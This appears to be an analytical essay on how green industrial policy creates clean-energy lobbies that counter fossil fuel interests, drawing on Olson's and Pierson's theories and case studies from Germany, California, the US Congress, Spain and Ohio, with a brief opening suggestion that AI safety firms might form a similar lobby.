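# How climate policy created green industries that lobby against fossil fuel interests, and whether AI safety firms could do the same

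## Why a few large losers outweigh many small winners, and how a law can change that

Green industrial policy uses subsidies, mandates and trade protection to build low-carbon industries such as wind, solar and batteries. Its stated purpose is usually to cut emissions and make clean technology cheaper, but many supporters also have a political reason for it. Unlike a carbon tax, which charges polluters, it pays firms that will then want to keep their subsidies. These firms will hire lobbyists and fund candidates, and in time they may become a countervailing lobby, an organised interest that pushes policy in the opposite direction from an existing powerful one. In climate politics, the powerful interests are the fossil incumbents, meaning established coal, oil, gas and fossil-dependent utility companies that stand to lose from climate policy. The same reasoning might apply to artificial intelligence,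 where organisations that test, audit, secure, certify or insure AI systems could come to defend the rules that bring them customers.

Climate policy seems to need a business lobby, even though far more people gain from a stable climate than from a coal mine's profits. In a democracy, the larger group should have more influence.

### Why small groups organise and large ones don't

*The Logic of Collective Action*, by the economist Mancur Olson (1965), gives the standard explanation. It challenges the assumption that people with a common interest will act together to further it. Successful lobbying benefits everyone in the group, including those who did nothing. A taxpayer who spends an evening writing letters against a wasteful subsidy gets a tiny share of the saving, and would get the same share if others wrote the letters instead. So rational, self-interested taxpayers don't write, even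 if every one of them wants the subsidy gone.

Olson argued that the problem grows with the size of the group. In a larger group, each member's share of the gain is smaller, a few members are less likely to gain enough to bear the cost themselves, and finding people and bargaining with them costs more. He called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains so much that it would pay for the whole effort alone. A "latent" group is so large that nobody notices whether any one member helps. It acts only under compulsion or in return for a "selective incentive", a reward that only contributors receive, such as insurance for members. Groups between these extremes may or may not organise, but their members can at least see who is shirking. Most industries are small enough to organise. Of 421 American trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members.

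A subsidy of $2 billion a year, funded by 130 million households and shared equally by 200 firms, would cost each household about $15 a year and give each firm $10 million. If a lobbying campaign could raise the subsidy's chance of survival by one percentage point, that would be worth $100,000 a year to each firm on average and cost each household about 15 cents. Both sides would have the same total at stake, about $20 million a year, but the firms would split it 200 ways and the households 130 million ways. A firm could hire someone for $100,000, while a household would have little reason to read a budget bill over 15 cents.

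The firms also have a free-rider problem. If the campaign costs $1 million, no single firm will pay for it to gain $100,000, although together they would gain $20 million. They need an association that charges each firm $5,000 in dues, and every firm will be tempted not to pay. Funding the campaign is easier when the firms' shares are unequal. A firm that collected $200 million of the subsidy would gain $2 million from the extra point, so it would fund the campaign alone and the others would benefit without paying. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and he cited evidence that in almost half of American trade associations a handful of members bore nearly half the cost.

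Established fossil fuel firms are like the 200 firms, except that they are defending mines, wells and power stations they have already paid for. The public is like the households but even harder to organise, because the benefits of a stable climate are spread over the whole world and many will go to people who are not yet born and cannot join a lobby. The theory does not easily explain why environmental organisations exist anyway, and Olson conceded that it offers little insight into philanthropic lobbies, whose supporters act on behalf of others. At most, then, it predicts that the climate side will be at a disadvantage.

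### How a policy changes the politics that follow

The same arithmetic applies whatever the 200 firms make. If coal companies lobby well because they are few and have a lot to lose, a government can try to create another small group that would lose a lot if a climate policy ended.

Once adopted, a policy affects the later politics that decide whether it survives or grows. Political scientists call this policy feedback. E. E. Schattschneider, who studied the American tariff, wrote in 1935 that "new policies create a new politics". In *When Effect Becomes Cause*, Pierson (1993) distinguished effects that work through resources and incentives from effects that work through what people notice and how they interpret it.

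A programme creates benefits, which Pierson called "spoils", and these give the recipients a reason to band together to defend it. American Civil War veterans did so after Congress first made their pensions more generous, and they then demanded more. A programme can also give a group the means to organise. The largest American farm lobby began this way. Under a 1914 law, the federal government and the states shared the cost of "county agents", who taught farmers better methods. Many states would pay for an agent only where farmers had formed an association, so farmers formed associations called Farm Bureaus. These joined into a national federation in 1919, which had 466,000 members by 1921.

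Critics then objected that public money was supporting a pressure group, and an agreement restricted what the county agents could do for the Farm Bureau. Its membership fell to 163,000 by 1933, even though it was helping to pass laws that farmers liked. Membership recovered for a while when the New Deal distributed farm subsidies through county agents. Olson concluded that farmers had joined for the agents' help and that political power was a by-product. A law can therefore create a lobby almost from nothing, but the lobby can shrink when the law stops supporting it.

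Some policies become hard to reverse with hardly any lobbying. Pierson argued that this happens when people make commitments because of a policy and cannot easily undo them. American Social Security pays today's pensions out of today's wages, so a switch to private accounts would make one generation pay for both its parents' retirement and its own. In his view, this made any major privatisation unfeasible in the Reagan years. A wind farm or a battery factory is a similar commitment on a much smaller scale.

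Voters are harder to mobilize than companies. Drawing on the political scientist Douglas Arnold, Pierson argued that the public responds to a policy only if people notice a result and can trace it to a government decision and to a politician they can reward or punish. This becomes less likely as the chain of causes gets longer. A manufacturer knows how a tariff affects its profits, but a shopper who pays more for shoes rarely thinks of trade policy. The benefits of green subsidies are hard to trace in this way. A tax credit goes to a company, which chooses a site and hires a builder, and a few years later somebody gets a job. The company's accountants know where the money came from, but the new employee may not know that a tax credit helped create the job.

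Pierson wrote that examples of feedback were easy to find, but that nobody had established how common it was or when to expect it. He also noted that policies can organise their opponents. The American regulatory laws of the early 1970s applied to many industries at once, so executives saw that they had interests in common and formed or revived organisations such as the Business Roundtable.

### Five steps, and what can break them

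Combining the two ideas gives the political argument for green industrial policy:

1. A policy pays firms.
2. The firms invest.
3. They organise.
4. Lawmakers heed or fear them.
5. The policy survives or expands.

Each of the five can fail, but if all of them hold, cheap and popular measures can make stricter ones easier to pass later. Scholars call this approach policy sequencing.

First, the money may go to firms that would have invested anyway. For the Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up?*, political scientists Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd interviewed people around two Ford battery plants in Michigan and Kentucky. Both plants stood to gain from the Inflation Reduction Act (IRA), the American climate law of 2022. Yet Ford and its partner had announced the Kentucky plant in 2021, and both states had courted carmakers for these sites for decades and offered large incentives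 of their own. The law helped these projects along, but a company in that position has less reason to fight for it.

Firms will not invest unless they expect the subsidy to last long enough to recover the cost of a factory, so a policy that looks unlikely to last may never gain the supporters it needs to survive. Investment can also make people complacent. Many of the people Bergquist and Shepherd interviewed thought that Ford had spent too much on the plants to pull back, whatever happened to federal incentives. In December 2025, Ford announced that it would shift both plants away from electric vehicles and lay off a large number of workers in Kentucky.

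Growth makes it harder for an industry to organise. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud (2007), in *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying*, asked why governments give so much help to declining industries like textiles and steel, when a growing industry's lobbying money should be just as welcome. In their model, a growing industry that wins a subsidy attracts new firms, which compete the extra profit away. A declining industry attracts no new firms, because the returns no longer cover the start-up costs, which the established firms paid long ago. The established firms keep what they win, so they lobby harder. In the example above, if the same $2 billion drew in another 200 firms, each firm would receive $5 million, and the extra point of survival would be worth only $50,000 to it. An old coal company roughly fits the model's declining industry, and a solar company its growing one.

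Workers and towns mostly did not make up for this at the two Ford plants. The future factory workers had not yet been hired, and many did not yet live nearby, while the neighbours who expected noise and ugliness already did. Construction workers came to county meetings in support, but their jobs were temporary, and Bergquist and Shepherd heard that they felt more loyalty to their union than to any employer. The local leaders who had brought in the plants defended state money for "this project" but showed little interest in clean-energy incentives in general.

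Firms that do organise may still fail to move lawmakers. The Waxman–Markey bill of 2009, which would have set up a national market in emission permits, provides good evidence of this. It passed the House of Representatives but failed in the Senate, after companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode used share prices to estimate what each listed company stood to gain or lose, and compared the estimates with lobbying records. According to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from Rode's institute at the University of Chicago, the expected winners outspent the expected losers, but the losers' lobbying was more effective. Lobbying by both sides together cut the bill's chance of passing from 55 to 42 percent.

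Those percentages depend on a model of what would have happened without any lobbying, so the ranking of the two sides is more reliable than the exact figures. The result only partly fits Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud's work, which suggests that the losers would spend more. Here the losers spent less and still shifted the odds in their favor. The winners could not easily have solved this by spending more, because extra lobbying brought diminishing returns on both sides, according to emLab, a research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Meng and Rode suggested that choosing carefully which firms receive free permits could raise the bill's odds of enactment.

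Party loyalty can also keep legislators from welcoming a new factory in their district. When Ford announced the Michigan plant, Tim Walberg, the Republican congressman whose district was to host it, did not acknowledge the news. Bergquist and Shepherd think that for legislators like him, the risk of giving the other party credit exceeded the benefit of pointing to new jobs.

Even a lobby that lawmakers listen to may save only part of a policy. Olson thought that a single industry is strong on issues specific to it, where it is normally the only organised force, and much weaker on questions that divide the country. Individual industries won tariffs and tax loopholes, while business as a whole failed to stop progressive taxation. By that logic, a wind-power credit is safest as an obscure clause in a tax bill and in more danger once it becomes the centrepiece of one party's climate programme.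 A policy's survival also doesn't prove that it is worthwhile, because the figures of $100,000 and 15 cents would be the same for a subsidy that cut no emissions.

### Which firms have something to defend

A company that would close without a policy is a different sort of ally from one that merely earns more because of it. Kupzok and Nahm, in *The Decarbonization Bargain*, call industries such as carmaking and energy-intensive manufacturing "decarbonizable". These industries have long belonged to fossil coalitions, but they can become more competitive by cutting emissions, which makes them open to a deal on climate goals. They are large and have old political connections. But a carmaker that loses its electric-vehicle subsidies can still sell petrol cars, while a young solar manufacturer may have no other business to fall back on and few allies in the legislature. A big company's support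 for a subsidy therefore doesn't show that the subsidy created a new lobby. That depends on whether the firm, or at least its stake in the matter, would exist without the policy.

The clean energy industry is also divided into manufacturers, developers and installers. Manufacturers make panels, turbines and batteries in a few expensive factories that cannot move, with permanent jobs in particular districts. They come closest to the small groups that organise easily. Developers plan, finance and often own wind and solar farms, which employ many people during construction and few afterwards. Much of what a developer could lose is projects it has not built yet. Installers, who put panels on roofs, are numerous and mostly small. They have little capital tied up and find it hard to organise, though nearly every legislator has some as constituents. All three groups want the subsidy, but they disagree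 about trade because panel manufacturers gain from a tariff on imported panels, while developers and installers have to pay it.

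## New wind and solar industries win their first fights, 1990 to 2015

Germany was an early test of the five steps. In 1990 its parliament guaranteed wind and solar generators a price for their electricity, and in 1996 the utilities that had to pay this price tried to lower it. By then wind power had grown enough to have defenders, and it kept its support. Renewable energy also kept its support in California in 2010 and in the US Congress in 2015, but it is harder to establish how much the new companies contributed to those results.

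### Germany's guaranteed price for wind power

In the 1980s, a few very large utilities with regional monopolies dominated German electricity and relied on coal and nuclear power. The government required them to buy renewable electricity at a price equal to the cost they avoided by not generating it themselves. The utilities counted only the fuel they saved, so the price was too low to attract many producers. At the end of 1989, Germany had about 20 megawatts of wind power, which a handful of large turbines can match today. German turbine makers relied partly on public money. At least 14 of them received grants for a total of 124 turbines between 1983 and 1991, according to *The politics and policy of energy system transformation* (Jacobsson and Lauber, 2006).

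The 1990 law introduced a feed-in tariff, a guaranteed price at which utilities must buy renewable power. Parliament set the price for wind and solar electricity at 90 percent of the average rate that final customers paid, or about 17 pfennigs (9 euro cents) per kilowatt-hour, rather than basing it on the cost of running a turbine. Supporters justified the price by pointing to the harm that coal plants caused without paying for it, which a leading Christian Democrat put at 3 to 5 euro cents per kilowatt-hour. Producers did not have to negotiate a contract or bid in an auction. The price was attractive for wind farms but far below the cost of solar power. Utilities could pass the expense on to their customers, so the tariff cost the government budget nothing and each household only a little.

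Germany hardly had a wind industry to lobby for this law. Its drafters mainly had a few hundred megawatts of small hydropower in mind. About 3,500 owners of small hydro plants, many of them political conservatives, campaigned for the law along with two solar energy groups. The utilities objected, but so little hydropower barely threatened them, and they were busy taking over East Germany's power sector. Public opinion also helped. Germans had been evenly divided on nuclear power before the 1986 Chernobyl accident, but within two years more than 70 percent were opposed. *Three decades of renewable electricity policy in Germany* (2022) describes a growing consensus among MPs of all parties that it was time to create markets for renewable energy, and all parties backed the law.

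The wind market then grew from about 20 megawatts in 1989 to almost 490 megawatts in 1995. A separate federal programme, which paid wind operators a few extra cents per kilowatt-hour, accounted for most of the turbines built up to 1992, so the feed-in law contributed mainly to the growth after that. Turbine makers and turbine owners, some of them farmers, belonged to the same association, which could now make an economic case for wind power as well as an environmental one.

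The utilities objected to the law for two reasons. It did not spread its cost across the country, so a utility with many turbines in its area paid more than the others. They had also seen how a subsidy could grow. Support for burning German coal, which they and their customers had to fund, had risen from €0.4 billion in 1975 to more than €4 billion a year in the early 1990s. In 1996, the utilities' association complained to the European Commission that the tariff broke the rules on state aid. The Ministry of Economic Affairs, their main ally in government, proposed to lower it. The Commission's competition department agreed, arguing that the price should come down as wind power became cheaper. Investors held back, and the market stagnated until 1998.

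In 1997, metalworkers, farmers and church groups joined the environmental, wind and solar associations in a mass demonstration against the government's proposed cut. VDMA, the association of German machinery makers, held a press conference in support. A parliamentary committee rejected the proposal by eight votes to seven. As many as 20 Christian Democrats appear to have been ready to vote against their own government in the full chamber. Jacobsson and Lauber take that number from Hermann Scheer, a Social Democratic MP and the first president of the solar campaign group Eurosolar, so it may be too high. But some conservatives did have a stake in wind. One Christian Democrat who was also a turbine executive said of the campaign that "we collaborate with both the Greens and the Communists".

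Party control cannot explain this result, because the governing parties had a majority and lost. Public opinion explains more of it. In a 1993 survey of 24 countries, concern about global warming was highest in Germany, which must have made it easier for MPs to rebel. But Germans were already worried about energy and climate in 1990, and the main change since then was in how many people earned a living from wind. The churches had no financial stake in wind, so money does not explain the whole alliance. The margin was also so thin that if one committee member had voted the other way, the same industry and demonstration might have failed.

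The German case also raises a doubt about Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud's argument that growing industries lobby weakly because newcomers compete away their gains. Jacobsson and Lauber found that new firms strengthened wind power politically. A newcomer may reduce what each older firm can gain from a subsidy, but it also brings workers, suppliers and customers. These matter more when industries compete for MPs' votes than when they compete on lobbying budgets.

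After the government gave up on the cut, larger companies began to build turbines and wind farms. But payments to wind farms were tied to retail electricity prices, and both fell after Germany opened its electricity market to competition in 1998. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens took office that year. Its economics minister preferred a quota for renewable power, so the coalition's MPs wrote their own bill, which parliament passed in March 2000 as the Renewable Energy Sources Act.

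The new law fixed prices for 20 years. A new wind turbine would earn 9.1 cents per kilowatt-hour for at least its first five years and 6.2 cents after that. The date of the change depended on how windy the site was. Solar power on buildings would earn 50.6 cents, about six times the old rate. Prices for new installations would fall every year. The law also spread the cost over the whole country. PreussenElektra, one of the big utilities, spoke in favour of sharing the cost this way, although it too would have preferred a quota, so the utilities were no longer united in opposition.

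The bill's supporters included environmental groups, two solar associations, three makers of solar cells and the metalworkers' union, IG Metall. VDMA, whose 3,000 or so member firms employed about a million people, also supported it. The main federation of German industry opposed it. The Social Democrats had an industrial reason to support the bill, because Germany's wind turbine industry had become the second largest in the world and a shrinking home market would have hurt it. This is close to what the five steps predict. But the change of government also mattered, since the previous coalition had refused for years to fund a large solar programme.

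The high price for solar power fits the five steps less well, because the solar industry was still tiny. One manufacturer, ASE, did threaten to move abroad, and it built a plant in Germany after being promised a new federal programme. Jacobsson and Lauber give more weight to local tariffs. Several dozen cities had adopted tariffs that covered the full cost of solar power, after activists petitioned for them, and MPs could see that people were willing to pay. By the end of 2002, Germany had more than a third of the world's wind capacity, and governments cut the tariffs deeply only later.

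### California's climate law on the ballot

California's 2006 climate law, AB 32, required the state to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2020. Proposition 23, a measure on the November 2010 ballot, would have suspended the law until unemployment fell to 5.5 percent for at least a year. Unemployment was then about 12 percent, and California had met that threshold only three times since 1976, so the suspension would have amounted to a repeal.

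Oil companies gave 93 percent of the $10.5 million that the measure's supporters raised, according to *Cultivating a Green Political Landscape* (Biber 2013). Two Texas refiners, Valero and Tesoro, gave two-thirds of the total. Both had invested in refineries for heavy, high-sulphur oil, which takes a lot of energy to process, and California's planned fuel standard under AB 32 would have penalised them for it. The opponents raised about $31 million. Thomas Steyer, an investor with interests in clean technology, gave $5 million with his wife, and the venture capitalists John Doerr and Vinod Khosla or their spouses gave about $3 million. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), one of the state's largest utilities, gave $500,000. Voters rejected the measure by 61.6 to 38.4 percent.

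Biber, a law professor, traces this result to the 1970s, when California set efficiency standards for appliances and stopped rewarding utilities for selling more power. Tax credits for renewable energy followed. In 2002 the state adopted a renewable portfolio standard, which requires a set share of electricity to come from renewable sources. Between 2006 and 2010, California attracted 40 to 50 percent of American venture capital for clean technology. The state therefore had rich investors who could pay for a campaign, and utilities that had money in renewable power.

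Earlier climate policy may also have reduced the number of its opponents. Chevron, California's largest oil company, and the state's Chamber of Commerce had both fought AB 32 in 2006 but stayed neutral on Proposition 23. Biber suggests that companies that had already spent money to comply with the law had less to gain from its repeal. Without Chevron and the Chamber, the measure's supporters got more than 70 percent of their money from outside California, and the measure's opponents could campaign against "Texas oil companies".

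The clean technology industry was probably less important than these sums suggest. Donors with a clear link to it gave at least 30 percent of the opposition's money, or about $9 million, which almost equalled the supporters' entire budget. But much of the rest came from environmental groups, unions and wealthy people with no clear link to the industry, such as Bill Gates, and together they could have outspent the oil companies on their own. Most of the industry's money also arrived late, from the end of September onward. In one poll that month the two sides were almost tied, but in another, in early summer, voters had opposed the measure by 48 to 36 percent. Proposition 23 would not have directly affected the renewable mandate, which may be why wind and solar companies did not do more.

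Biber also compared the vote across counties. Party was by far the strongest predictor, with Proposition 23 doing worse where the Democratic candidate for governor did better. A county's actual or potential renewable power output had no relationship with its vote. County totals cannot show why individuals voted as they did, and power output does not account for factories and research jobs, but the comparison provides no evidence that wind and solar farms persuaded nearby residents to oppose the proposition.

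Party does not fully explain the result, though. Proposition 23 lost in several counties with more registered Republicans than Democrats, including San Diego, and more people voted against it than voted for the Democratic candidates for governor or senator. Californians did not automatically choose the green option either. On the same day, they rejected an $18 vehicle fee to fund state parks and, against the advice of environmental groups, passed a measure that made it harder to raise government fees. The campaign against Proposition 23 avoided climate change because its polling showed that arguments about it appealed only to people already on the campaign's side. It talked instead about Texas oil, clean energy jobs and public health. A clean energy industry may have helped most by making the jobs argument believable, even where it employed few people.

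Chevron and the Chamber of Commerce are the best evidence for Biber's theory, but he notes that they may have expected the measure to lose. Oil companies may also have feared that angry politicians would respond with a tax on oil production. PG&E had already supported AB 32 in 2006, so if policy changed its interests, the policies of earlier decades did so. Organised labour was divided, unlike the metalworkers in Germany. Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 23, Suspension of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Reduction Law Initiative (2010)* lists a leader of the state's building trades council among the measure's supporters.

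### An American wind credit that kept expiring

The German tariff would continue unless parliament cut it, and AB 32 unless voters suspended it. The main federal subsidy for American wind power lacked this advantage, because it expired whenever Congress failed to renew it.

Congress created this production tax credit in the Energy Policy Act of 1992. It gave wind farms 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, adjusted for inflation, for their first ten years of output. Oil prices had jumped after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and both parties wanted an energy bill. *Politics in the U.S. energy transition* (Stokes and Breetz, 2018) found that the credit caused little debate. The White House had removed a similar idea from its own plan, but both parties' proposals in Congress included a version of it. Lobbyists on all sides were focused on oil drilling in an Arctic wildlife refuge, fuel economy rules for cars and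 the regulation of nuclear power. Wind power was barely a commercial business, and few people expected it to grow. As in Germany two years earlier, fossil fuel companies were more concerned about other issues.

Wind farm owners did not receive the whole benefit. Many owed too little tax to use the credit, so they brought in outside investors who could use it and who kept part of its value. Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Electricity Production Tax Credit* (2020), a briefing by Congress's own research staff, lists the ten renewals that followed up to 2015:

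| Renewal signed | Wind credit extended to | Gap before renewal |
|---|---|---|
| December 1999 | end of 2001 | 5½ months |
| March 2002 | end of 2003 | 2 months |
| October 2004 | end of 2005 | 9 months |
| August 2005 | end of 2007 | none |
| December 2006 | end of 2008 | none |
| October 2008 | end of 2009 | none |
| February 2009 | end of 2012 | none |
| January 2013 | end of 2013 | 1 day |
| December 2014 | end of 2014 | almost 12 months |
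| December 2015 | end of 2019 | almost 12 months |

Congress always covered the gaps retroactively, but developers could not know in advance that it would. The December 2014 renewal left them less than two weeks to start building. According to Stokes and Breetz, the uncertainty caused booms and busts in wind construction.

Congress renewed the wind tax credit ten times in 16 years, under presidents of both parties, but these renewals are weak evidence that lawmakers feared the wind industry in particular. Congressional Research Service's *Energy Tax Provisions That Expired in 2016 ("Tax Extenders")* (2017) explains that much of this legislation renewed most or all expired tax breaks together, so a legislator who wanted any one of them had a reason to vote for the rest. Olson would have expected a single industry to do well in this kind of obscurity. State renewable mandates also helped build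 the wind industry, because utilities used wind power to meet most of the mandates' requirements.

Solar companies left clearer signs of organised lobbying. In early 2005, their trade association counted only about 20,000 solar jobs nationwide, but it approached Republicans whose states and districts had some of them. It had more success in the Senate than in the House. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 included an investment tax credit worth 30 percent of the cost of a solar installation, capped at $2,000 for homes. Congress extended the credit by one year in 2006 and by eight years in 2008.

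Circumstances favoured the lobby here too. Oil prices had doubled, so Congress again wanted an energy bill, and the Senate's requirement of 60 votes to end debate forced Republicans to compromise. The 2005 law still gave about one and a half times as much to nuclear power and fossil fuels as to renewables and energy efficiency. In 2008, the financial crisis let supporters present the solar credit as a way to create jobs.

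Stokes and Breetz argue that the solar tax credit and net metering together later gave rise to solar leasing companies. Most states had adopted net metering, which pays households the retail price for the surplus solar power they send to the grid. When the credit next came up for renewal, in 2015, the industry that lobbied for it was much larger than it had been when it asked for the credit ten years before.

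### The trade of December 2015

By late 2015 the wind credit had expired again, the solar credit had a year left, and Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress. Oil producers wanted Congress to end the US ban on most crude oil exports, which dated from the 1970s. *Budget bill boosts oil exports renewable energy*, a news report on the budget deal, names ConocoPhillips and Hess among the companies that lobbied to end the ban while oil prices were at their lowest in seven years.

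Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, had tried to lift the oil export ban in an earlier transport bill but could not get enough Democratic votes. Reuters (2015) reported that during the budget talks he told his Democratic counterpart, Harry Reid, that lifting the ban was what he wanted most. Few Democrats favoured oil exports, and Reid saw a chance to ask for things he had never been able to get. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress reaches sweeping deal on spending, oil export ban* (2015) reported that he publicly insisted that any deal include policies to reduce carbon emissions. Many Democrats wanted to extend the wind and solar credits for ten years or permanently, while the oil billionaires Charles and David Koch lobbied Republicans to reject them. The two sides settled on five years. The wind credit would shrink by 20 percent for projects begun in 2017, 40 percent for 2018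 and 60 percent for 2019, and then end.

Congress passed the deal as part of a $1.8 trillion budget, by 65 to 33 in the Senate and 316 to 113 in the House, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Spending Bill to End Oil Export Ban* (2015). In a speech in the Congressional Record (2015), a Democratic senator defended the deal by arguing that the credits would create or protect more than 100,000 clean energy jobs.

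The wind and solar credits did better than most other energy tax breaks in the same legislation, which generally got only two years, 2015 and 2016, when 2015 was almost over. Stokes and Breetz credit the solar industry's lobbying. Years of solar construction may also have given Reid, a powerful senator, a reason to ask for these credits over other things. He represented Nevada, which had one of the highest solar capacities per person of any state, and he sponsored an annual clean energy conference in Las Vegas.

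But oil producers also got what they had lobbied for in 2015, so the clean energy industry did not defeat the fossil fuel incumbents. Without the oil producers' request, Reid would have had much less to bargain with. Low oil prices helped too, because Democrats no longer feared that voters would blame them for a rise in petrol prices if exports began. Republicans could demand an end to the export ban because they controlled Congress, but they had to make concessions because they needed Democratic votes in the Senate.

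In December 2019, Congress renewed the wind credit for projects begun in 2020 at 60 percent of its full value, up from the 40 percent it had set for 2019. Congress could have let the credit expire as planned if falling costs had made it unnecessary.

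## Where the new industries lost or defended poor policy, 2005 to 2019

Other governments copied Germany's guaranteed price for renewable power, and some later broke the guarantee. Spain broke it for solar plants already running, although their owners had invested heavily and organised to defend their income. In Kansas, wind companies helped negotiate the end of the mandate that had created their market. American ethanol producers kept government support for decades, but researchers still disagree about whether their fuel cuts emissions.

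### Spain cuts the payments it had promised

In 2007 the Spanish government offered new solar plants more than 40 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 25 years. It planned for about 400 megawatts by 2010, but developers installed more than 2,500 megawatts in 2008, close to half of the solar capacity added worldwide that year.

Unlike Germany, Spain kept regulated electricity prices below the full cost of the system, and the shortfall became a debt that passed €25 billion by 2013. The debt predated the solar boom, but the boom made it grow faster. In late 2010 a Socialist government limited the hours per year for which existing solar plants could earn the guaranteed price. A conservative government ended subsidies for new plants in January 2012. In 2013 it abolished the guaranteed price for existing plants and paid them only enough to earn what it considered a reasonable return, about 7.4 percent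 a year before tax. Foreign investors brought dozens of claims under an international energy treaty that Spanish owners could not use.

The fourth of the five steps failed, because lawmakers heard the industry's complaints and cut its income anyway. Pierson thought commitments would make a policy hard to reverse, but they protect it only if a reversal would also hurt the government. A solar plant costs very little to run, so its owner will keep selling power even at a price that doesn't repay the loan. Spain could therefore cut the payments without losing the electricity. The German cell maker ASE had more bargaining power in the 1990s because it could threaten to move abroad.

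The speed of the boom also hurt the industry. The government capped new solar projects in late 2008 and construction almost stopped the next year, so many of the builders and their workers had left by the time the owners needed allies. Spain's large utilities, whose gas plants were often idle, wanted the cuts. The financial crisis may explain them, since Spain was also cutting public wages and freezing pensions, and even a better-connected industry might have lost money. A change of government does not explain them, because both main parties made cuts.

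### German panel makers lose to China

The high solar tariff in Germany's law of 2000 went to the owners of solar panels, wherever the panels were made. At first this helped German factories, and by 2008 a German company, Q-Cells, was the world's largest maker of solar cells. Then Chinese manufacturers built much bigger factories with cheap loans from state banks, and prices collapsed. Q-Cells filed for insolvency in 2012, and SolarWorld, another large German manufacturer, did so in 2017. Installers gained from the cheap panels and put up about 7,500 megawatts a year from 2010 to 2012, more than ever before.

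In 2012 SolarWorld led a group of manufacturers that asked the European Commission for duties on Chinese panels. Installers and developers formed an alliance to oppose the duties. The German government also opposed them because it feared that China would retaliate against other German exports. The Commission settled for a minimum price and a limit on import volumes, and let both lapse in 2018.

The industry was therefore divided when it most needed to defend the tariff. The surcharge that paid for renewable power rose from 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2009 to 5.3 cents in 2013, and in 2012 the government proposed a steep cut in solar payments. Eastern German states with solar factories helped delay the bill in parliament's upper house. The delay led to some changes but did not stop the cut. By 2014 annual solar installations had fallen below 2,000 megawatts.

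The argument failed at the second step for the manufacturers, because the subsidy increasingly led to investment in China. It failed at the third step for the industry as a whole, because manufacturers and installers organised against each other. The tariff still succeeded as climate policy in one respect, because it helped make solar panels cheap everywhere. But cheap imports drove out the manufacturers, the firms most likely to fight for the tariff.

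### How American utilities learned to fight back

The political scientist Leah Stokes studied what happened to clean energy laws in Texas, Kansas, Arizona and Ohio in *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020). She interviewed 108 people who had worked on or against these laws. The book's main idea is the "fog of enactment", which Wuebben (2020), reviewing the book in *Energy Policy*, describes as the gap between what people expect of a law and what it does. In Stokes's survey of state politicians and their aides, only 20 percent thought they could be very certain of a bill's effects, even in the policy area they knew best.

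This uncertainty helps new industries at first. Stokes and Breetz compared eight American policies for wind, solar, biofuels and electric vehicles, and found that established companies often ignored a new technology while it was small and began to resist it once it threatened their business. As a new industry grows, its policy gains defenders, but the growth also alerts the companies that stand to lose, an effect the simple five-step argument leaves out.

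American utilities and fossil fuel companies could also use in one state what they had learned in another. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings state legislators and companies together to write model bills, adopted one in 2012 to repeal renewable energy mandates. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Renewable Energy Companies Use New Clout in Statehouses* (2014), the ALEC task force that wrote it had about 130 legislators and 50 companies as members, and none of the companies was in renewable energy. The Energy and Policy Institute's *Attacks on Renewable Energy Policy by Fossil Fuel Interests 2013-2014* found that the utilities' trade association worked with ALEC on a second model text, against net metering. In Arizona, the largest utility spent $11 million on the 2014 election of the commissioners who regulated it, and by 2017 the state had ended net metering.

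### Ohio freezes its mandate, then ends it

In 2008 Ohio's lawmakers voted 93 to 1 for a law that required 12.5 percent of the state's electricity to come from renewable sources by 2025. It also required large cuts in energy use. Then the recession reduced demand for power, and drilling in shale rock made natural gas cheap. Gas rose from 2 percent of Ohio's electricity in 2008 to 34 percent in 2018, when renewable sources supplied only 2 percent.

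The campaign against the law began in 2011. Inside Climate News reported that a group with funding from two coal companies commissioned a study of the law from the Beacon Hill Institute, then part of a Boston university. The institute forecast a loss of 9,750 jobs, using a model that left out the falling cost of wind and solar power. ALEC sent the study to its members in the Ohio legislature, and five months later one of them introduced a repeal bill, which died in committee.

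The opponents then tried a milder approach, and in 2014 the legislature froze the mandate for two years and set up a committee to study it. FirstEnergy, a large Ohio utility, and the state's Chamber of Commerce supported the freeze. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association and companies such as Whirlpool and Honeywell opposed it, so the law had business support outside the energy industry. But the committee's 12 legislators had received $830,000 in campaign contributions from utilities and from oil, gas and coal companies. One of them, Bill Seitz, invited ten lobbyists for these industries to help decide "what that report is going to say". He also promoted siting restrictions that stopped any large new wind farms. In December 2016 John Kasich, the Republican governor, vetoed an attempt to extend the freeze.

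In July 2019 his successor signed a much more drastic law, House Bill 6. It cut the mandate to 8.5 percent and ended it after 2026, according to the University of Houston Law Center. It also ended the energy efficiency programme and charged customers $150 million a year for two nuclear plants that FirstEnergy wanted to save. An amendment added subsidies for two old coal plants whose owners included all of Ohio's other electricity distribution utilities, which gave each of them a reason to support the bill. Several unions supported it to protect jobs at the plants. Even some solar developers gained. *Ohio Enacts Sweeping Energy Legislation*, by O'Donnell, Pirik and Vorys, describes a fund of $20 million a year for six large solar projects that already had permits.

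Renewable energy companies, consumer advocates and environmental groups fought the bill, but it passed in three and a half months. Prosecutors say FirstEnergy and its affiliates paid about $60 million in bribes to get it passed, according to Canary Media's *Consequences continue as bill at center of Ohio utility corruption scandal*. ABC News' *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme* (2026) reported new charges against two former executives in June 2026, after a mistrial. A later law ended the coal subsidies, but by then customers had paid nearly half a billion dollars, according to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel.

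Stokes argues that a decade of attacks had left few clean energy advocates or jobs in Ohio to resist the 2019 law. On this account, the argument failed at the second step, because the freeze and the limits on turbines discouraged investment and left the industry too weak to stop the law. But an environmental group had counted 25,000 new clean energy jobs in the state by 2017, which is hard to reconcile with her description. If the count is right, the argument failed at the fourth step, because the jobs existed and lawmakers paid little attention to them. The bribery makes it even harder to judge how ordinary lobbying would have turned out. However, Ohio's House had already voted to gut the mandate in 2017 by a veto-proof majority, so the mandate was in trouble before the alleged scheme.

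### Kansas wind companies trade away their mandate

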